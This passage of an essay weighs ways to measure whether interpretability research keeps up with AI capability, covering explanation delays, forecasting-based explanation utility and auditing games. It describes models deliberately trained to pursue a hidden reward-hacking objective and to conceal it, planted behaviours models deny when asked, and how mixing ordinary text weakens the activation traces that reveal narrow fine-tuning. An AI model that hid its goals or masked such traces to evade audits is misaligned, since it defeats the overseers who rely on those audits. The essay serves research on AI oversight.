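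Judging an explanation of a model is a task of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If models stay weak at such work while their time horizons on software tasks keep doubling, capability growth could speed up without helping interpretability much.

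### Papers and features

Effort and output are easy to count. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts the papers that five leading AI conferences accepted each year. The total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, doubling about every 32 months. The largest autoencoders in Anthropic's studies grew from about 131,000 features in October 2023 to 34 million in May 2024, doubling about every four weeks.

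If both numbers measured understanding, it would take about nine times as long to double as METR's horizon according to the conference figures, but about a quarter as long according to the number of features. The conference figures cover all AI research, but even a count of interpretability papers alone would not measure understanding, because a paper that refutes an earlier explanation counts as much as the paper it refutes. Researchers can raise the number of features just by buying more computing power.

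### A backlog with invented numbers

A better measure would count both the structures that matter in a model and those researchers have mapped. Nobody has these counts, but a made-up example shows what we could learn from them. Suppose generation k of a model brings 1,000 × 2ᵏ new structures, and researchers map 100 × 3ᵏ in the same period. Suppose also that everything they map stays true of later models.

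| Generation | New structures | Newly mapped | Backlog | Share of all structures mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,600 | 13% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 900 | 5,700 | 19% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,700 | 11,000 | 27% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 8,100 | 18,900 | 39% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 24,300 | 26,600 | 58% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 72,900 | 17,700 | 86% |
| 7 | 128,000 | 145,700 | 0 | 100% |

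Through generation 5, the backlog and the share of structures that researchers understand both grow every generation. A pessimist who tracks the backlog and an optimist who tracks the share could therefore disagree about whether understanding is keeping up, even though both read the table correctly. Mapping first outpaces arrival in generation 6, and in generation 7 researchers could map 218,700 structures but only 145,700 remain unmapped.

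The long-run result is sensitive to the growth rates. If researchers multiplied their output by 2.5 each generation instead of 3, they would clear the backlog in generation 12 instead of generation 7. Forecasting the date therefore requires measuring the growth of understanding quite precisely.

But the long run may not matter if a dangerous model arrives first. Imagine a second field that starts with more researchers but grows more slowly, mapping 900 × 1.5ᵏ structures per generation. It never catches up, but in generation 3 its backlog is about 7,700, compared with 11,000 for the faster-growing field. The faster-growing field doesn't have the smaller backlog until generation 4. If the first model that could do irreversible damage came in generation 3, people would be safer with the slower-growing field.

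Carry-over, the share of existing knowledge that remains true of the next model, matters most when a field is growing slowly. It has surprisingly little effect here because output triples each generation, so most of what researchers know is recent. If half of their knowledge went out of date with each generation, they would still clear the backlog in generation 7, though only just, and even if all of it did, they would clear it in generation 8. If output only doubled, in step with the new structures, the mapped share would stay at 10% with full carry-over and fall towards 7% with half.

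### The delay before an explanation

Dates are easier to find than counts of structures. We can ask how long after an ability appeared somebody explained it, and whether that delay is getting shorter. The explanations that researchers cite most often give these results:

| Ability | Starting point | Explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt | GPT-3, May 2020 | Induction heads, March 2022 | 22 months |
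| Completing a sentence with the right name | GPT-2, February 2019 | Name circuit, November 2022 | 45 months |
| Getting from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas | Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | Traced graph, March 2025 | 5 months |

The last row is weak evidence that the field is speeding up, because Haiku was not the first model that could answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. GPT-3 could already answer some of them, and if we count from its release, the delay is 58 months, the longest of all. The end dates are uncertain too, because Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for induction heads in large models, and the Dallas graph explains the answer to only one prompt.

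Any such table is also biased, because it leaves out abilities that nobody has explained. Suppose ten abilities appeared six years ago, and researchers explained three of them after two, three and four years. The average delay for those three is three years, but the median delay for all ten is more than six years, because seven are still unexplained. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have standard methods for including those patients. A fair measure of the delay would start from a list of abilities chosen before anyone knew which ones researchers would explain.

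A delay also matters more when capability grows faster. During a 22-month delay, models' horizons would become about nine times as long if they doubled every seven months, and about 70 times as long if they doubled every 3.6 months. Researchers could therefore spend the same time on each explanation as before and still fall further behind the newest models.

### Predicting behaviour before testing it

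Instead of asking when an explanation appeared, we can ask what people can do with it. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called explanation utility. People forecast what a model will do on inputs that played no part in building the explanation, and some of them see the explanation while others don't. Then

explanation utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

If people are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with it, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. This measure directly tests the most demanding grade of understanding, and it applies equally to circuits, probes and written reports on a model's thoughts. Barez and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for debugging, which scores an explanation by how much it raises the chance that someone fixes an error.

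Testers need situations in which the model's behaviour is uncertain. If a model behaves badly in two situations out of a hundred, someone who always predicts good behaviour is right 98% of the time, and even a perfect explanation could add only two percentage points. Testers also have to give both groups the same background. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may work out the prompt and then guess an explanation from it. Its reports would help a forecaster who had not seen the prompt, without revealing anything about how the model had reasoned.

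A harder test would be to forecast the properties of a model that has not been trained yet. Researchers could study one generation, publish sealed predictions about the next, and open them after it is trained. This would meet Yudkowsky's objection to graphs drawn after the fact, and it would address the fear of a sharp left turn, a sudden jump in what AI can do. If explanations of the old model predicted the new one no better than simple trends did, researchers would not have learned the part that matters for safety.

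Advance prediction might even provide the missing common unit. METR's horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Researchers could similarly find the longest task for which people given an explanation can correctly predict, half the time, a choice the model will make at the end. Both horizons would be measured in hours. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the prediction horizon doubled every six, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and "falling behind" would have a definite meaning. The prediction horizon would depend on which choices people had to predict, just as METR's horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. The prediction horizon might also start very low, since most current explanations concern the choice of a single token.

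Human forecasters would be the main expense. Barez and colleagues call such studies expensive and subjective, and say that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in another field. There may also come a point where no explanation helps. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes an anonymous researcher at a frontier laboratory who described three milestones in the loss of understanding: people being unable to understand how a model works at all, the model no longer reasoning in readable text, and the model achieving things that it could not explain to us even if it tried its best. The growth of unwritten reasoning suggests that the second is already under way. If the third happened, the utility measured in this test would fall towards zero however good the tools became.

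### Auditing games

A third possible measure is whether auditors can find a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. Amodei based his hopes for a reliable scan partly on such an exercise, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025.

Researchers gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. When they then trained it to exploit most of these biases, it began to exploit the rest, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal rather than a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model.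 The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

That result favours access to a model's internals, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents. Giving an auditor access to the weights but not the data would have been a better test.

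Four teams are too few to reveal a trend, and people are too slow to repeat the exercise for every new model. Later in 2025, Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing. On the same model, agents found the hidden objective in 13% of individual investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. If investigations succeeded independently, ten would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognize which findings were right.

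AuditBench, released in 2026, broadens the comparison. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. An agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts and need no access to the target's internals. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone did not make the agent more successful, which is evidence against judging a tool by how well it performs alone.

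The agent also found a planted flaw more easily when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than from example conversations. Marks and colleagues had begun with documents, so their teams may have had a fairly easy model to audit.

Several things could make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with a short, narrow burst of extra training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that such training leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the traces are often clear enough to reveal what the training was about. The traces became fainter when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. A flaw that grows out of months of training on millions of tasks might leave no such traces. A planted flaw is also usually something people can describe in a sentence, because someone had to think of it.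 Finally, an auditor in an auditing game knows that there is probably something to find.

Planted flaws could, in one respect, be harder to find than ordinary ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its secret, whereas nobody had trained early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to conceal their habit of answering English messages in Russian. A low score in an auditing game therefore doesn't necessarily mean that auditors would miss most ordinary faults.

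Developers could test how well planted flaws represent natural ones by listing every serious fault that appears after a model's release and checking which ones the audit had already found. If the audit had found 25 of 40 such faults, its success rate would be at most 63%, because there may be others that nobody has noticed yet. Auditors should also examine some models without planted flaws. Otherwise, an auditor who reports a flaw in every model would get a perfect score.

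### Standards for a single explanation

All these measures depend on knowing whether an explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers test different methods with incompatible scores, often choose examples on which a method works, and leave out comparisons with simpler alternatives. They propose judging every method on five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness:* do the parts that an explanation calls important really have large effects when researchers change them?
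- *Completeness:* how much of the behaviour do those parts account for?
- *Stability:* would the finding survive a different random seed or a reworded prompt?
- *Causal validity:* are the parts necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to produce it and specific to it?
- *Human interpretability:* can people use the explanation to predict or repair the model?

For causal validity, suppose a model completes 80% of sentences correctly. It falls to 20% when researchers disable a proposed circuit, and reaches 60% when they disable everything else. Then

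necessity = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, sufficiency = 60/80 = 0.75

Neither score is enough on its own. Disabling an entire layer might destroy the ability and give a necessity score of nearly 1, but it would destroy many other abilities too. Barez and colleagues therefore add specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others.

These standards would have caught several problems that researchers found only later. For example, two autoencoders that share 30% of their features score poorly on stability. But one proposed measure of completeness is the share of loss recovered, which Bushnaq criticized because almost any reconstruction looks good compared with a model missing a layer. Barez and colleagues also allow less disruptive baselines, such as replacing the layer's activity with its average, which would inflate the explanation's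 score less. They acknowledge that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, that a method can do well on one task and badly on another, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies.

The framework also scores one explanation of one behaviour in one model. To measure a trend, researchers would have to choose a list of behaviours and repeat the tests on each new model with the same budget. They would need to add behaviours as new abilities appeared, or the tests would measure only how well people understand old abilities.

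According to TechRadar, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his co-author West want people to keep enough insight to oversee AI, but don't think people need to understand every parameter. They argue that even partial understanding is useful if it helps catch risks early. They also warn that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding". If the goal is to keep enough insight for oversight, someone has to be able to tell when people no longer have it, and a count of mapped features can't show that.

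### Results that would favour each position

The strongest evidence that understanding will fall behind would come from a repeated prediction test. If the same effort produced less explanation utility with each generation, and the loss came mainly from new abilities, that would support both this view and the claim that the newest structures are the dangerous ones. Longer explanation delays would also support the view, provided the figures included abilities that nobody had explained. A growing backlog would not be enough, because the backlog in the example grew for five generations before researchers cleared it.

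Optimists need a trend in the other direction that lasts for several generations of models and covers longer tasks as well as single tokens. A sudden improvement on one kind of neuron or one family of models would be encouraging but could easily stop. Optimists also need understanding to become sufficient before AI becomes dangerous, and no interpretability experiment can show when AI will become dangerous.

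Someone who thinks partial understanding is enough can accept a widening gap. Their view gains support if audits find most of the natural faults that later come to light, if different checks rarely miss the same fault, and if success rates hold up on new models, even when researchers have mapped very little of them. A single serious deception that passed every check would weaken the view more than years of slow progress in mapping. A run of clean audits would support it only weakly, because audits that didn't work would also come back clean.

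Most of these tests require the newest models, their training data and records of their faults, which only the developers have. METR needed special access to Anthropic for its estimate, and even then could not publish much of its best evidence. A company could measure its understanding of its models just as carefully, but it could have similar reasons to keep the results private, especially if they showed that its tools were failing.
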